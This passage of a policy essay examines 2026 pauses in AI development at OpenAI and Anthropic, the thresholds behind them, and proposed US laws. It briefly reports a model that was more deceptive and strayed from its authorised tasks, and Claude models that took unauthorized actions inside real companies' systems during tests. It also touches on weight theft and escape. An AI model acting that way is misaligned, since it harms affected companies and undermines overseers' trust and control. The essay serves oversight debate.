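OpenAI's suspension of work on Astra was tied to a threshold set in advance. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, and that the Astra pause was the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about its plans to delay the release. But OpenAI had not decided beforehand what would be enough to resume work, and it was still working out its new security requirements in the weeks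 after the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI based its next decision on a model's behaviour rather than its capability. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Shelving the release kept the model away from customers, but OpenAI still had to protect the weights and contain any copies it used internally.

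Anthropic also stopped some work after its models entered real companies' systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Most of the training had resumed by September, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

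In November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with proposals for legislation. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security before training these models. No incident prompted the delay, which was mainly intended to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

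Some press reports described this as a delayed release, but the difference matters for containment. If pretraining hasn't begun, there are no new weights to steal, whereas delaying only the release would leave thieves just as much time to steal them. Anthropic also held back other models separately. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

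The table lists the main decisions and whether a published threshold triggered them.

| Decision | Trigger | Threshold set in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some uses of its models in research clusters | Hugging Face incident | No |
| OpenAI suspends much of its work on Astra | Possible Critical hacking ability | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | The incident and the evidence about Astra | Partly |
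| Anthropic pauses risky training and tests | Intrusions during tests | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | A company standard, not a capability threshold |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | A new, higher standard | No |

Companies can evidently stop without a prior commitment, but most of these decisions followed an incident or a bad test result. A developer that waits for an incident may find out only after its model weights have been stolen. A threshold set in advance can take effect earlier, as it did with Astra.

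Anthropic's delay is also relevant to its own argument about pausing alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. Anthropic accepted the delay without waiting for competitors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a disaster, though the price may have risen for other reasons.

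Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic lost by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if such a public pause were fake, someone inside would probably expose it. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic with employee-like access could help settle such questions if the company lets them see its training schedule.

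### Taking the decision away from developers

Anthropic and OpenAI already disagreed in June about who should decide to slow down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development and planned to help build systems for doing so. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules.

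By November Amodei was asking for legislation. Johnson reports that Amodei proposed slowing development either by limiting the computing power used for AI research or by blocking the training and deployment of new models until safeguards catch up. He prefers blocking because it gives companies a reason to improve safety technology. They could proceed once their controls were strong enough, whereas a cap on computing power would slow them down however good their controls were. A federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is necessary.

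Amodei also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Under the earlier assumption, inherent risk doubles every four months. If each doubling comes from a new generation of models and the wait adds fully to the time between generations, the risk would rise 512-fold in three years with no wait, about 270-fold with a 14-day wait, and about 36-fold with a 90-day wait. Companies would continue other research while they waited, so both waits would probably slow the growth in risk by less than these figures suggest.

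According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, all three major bills on frontier AI before the US Congress in December would let the government block dangerous models, though none of them is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government could block models but would have no fixed standard for deciding when to do so.

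Approval before release comes too late for most containment problems, because by then the weights have existed for months and agents may have been running inside the company for nearly as long. Most of the companies' decisions in 2026 concerned training, testing or internal use. A rule aimed at theft and escape would have to require approval before training or before the first internal use, and a further check before release. Amodei's proposal to block training would allow this. The SAFE AI Act would too, if its evaluators could stop work as well as observe it.

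Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes a wider set of powers. It calls for mandatory government tests before the most advanced models are released, and for legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities, starting with graduated limits on AI that does AI research autonomously. For other capabilities, Microsoft wants lawmakers to give governments authority in advance. A government could begin by demanding information, tests and safeguards, and later restrict access to computing power or take stronger public control.

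Microsoft wants an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits, but it has not yet proposed an outright ban. An approval process makes sense when good enough controls could bring the risk within the limit. If no controls could, a prohibition is clearer, because an approval process would only give companies an incentive to argue that an impossible case is merely difficult.

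A national rule would answer much of Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, since it would also bind the company's American competitors. Foreign developers could continue, but by Amodei's figures a shared pause of a few months would usually leave American companies ahead of Chinese ones. Better security for model weights would also protect that lead, because a theft could erase it at once.

Mowshowitz doesn't trust companies to judge their own arguments, but he also objects that an arbitrary veto over releases could give a government limitless leverage over companies. Officials could use the veto to punish a company they disliked or to demand a model without safeguards. A published limit on risk would make such abuse harder, because a company that had met the limit could challenge a refusal in court. The law should also specify what evidence ends a pause, so that neither a government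 nor a developer can change the conditions once work has stopped.
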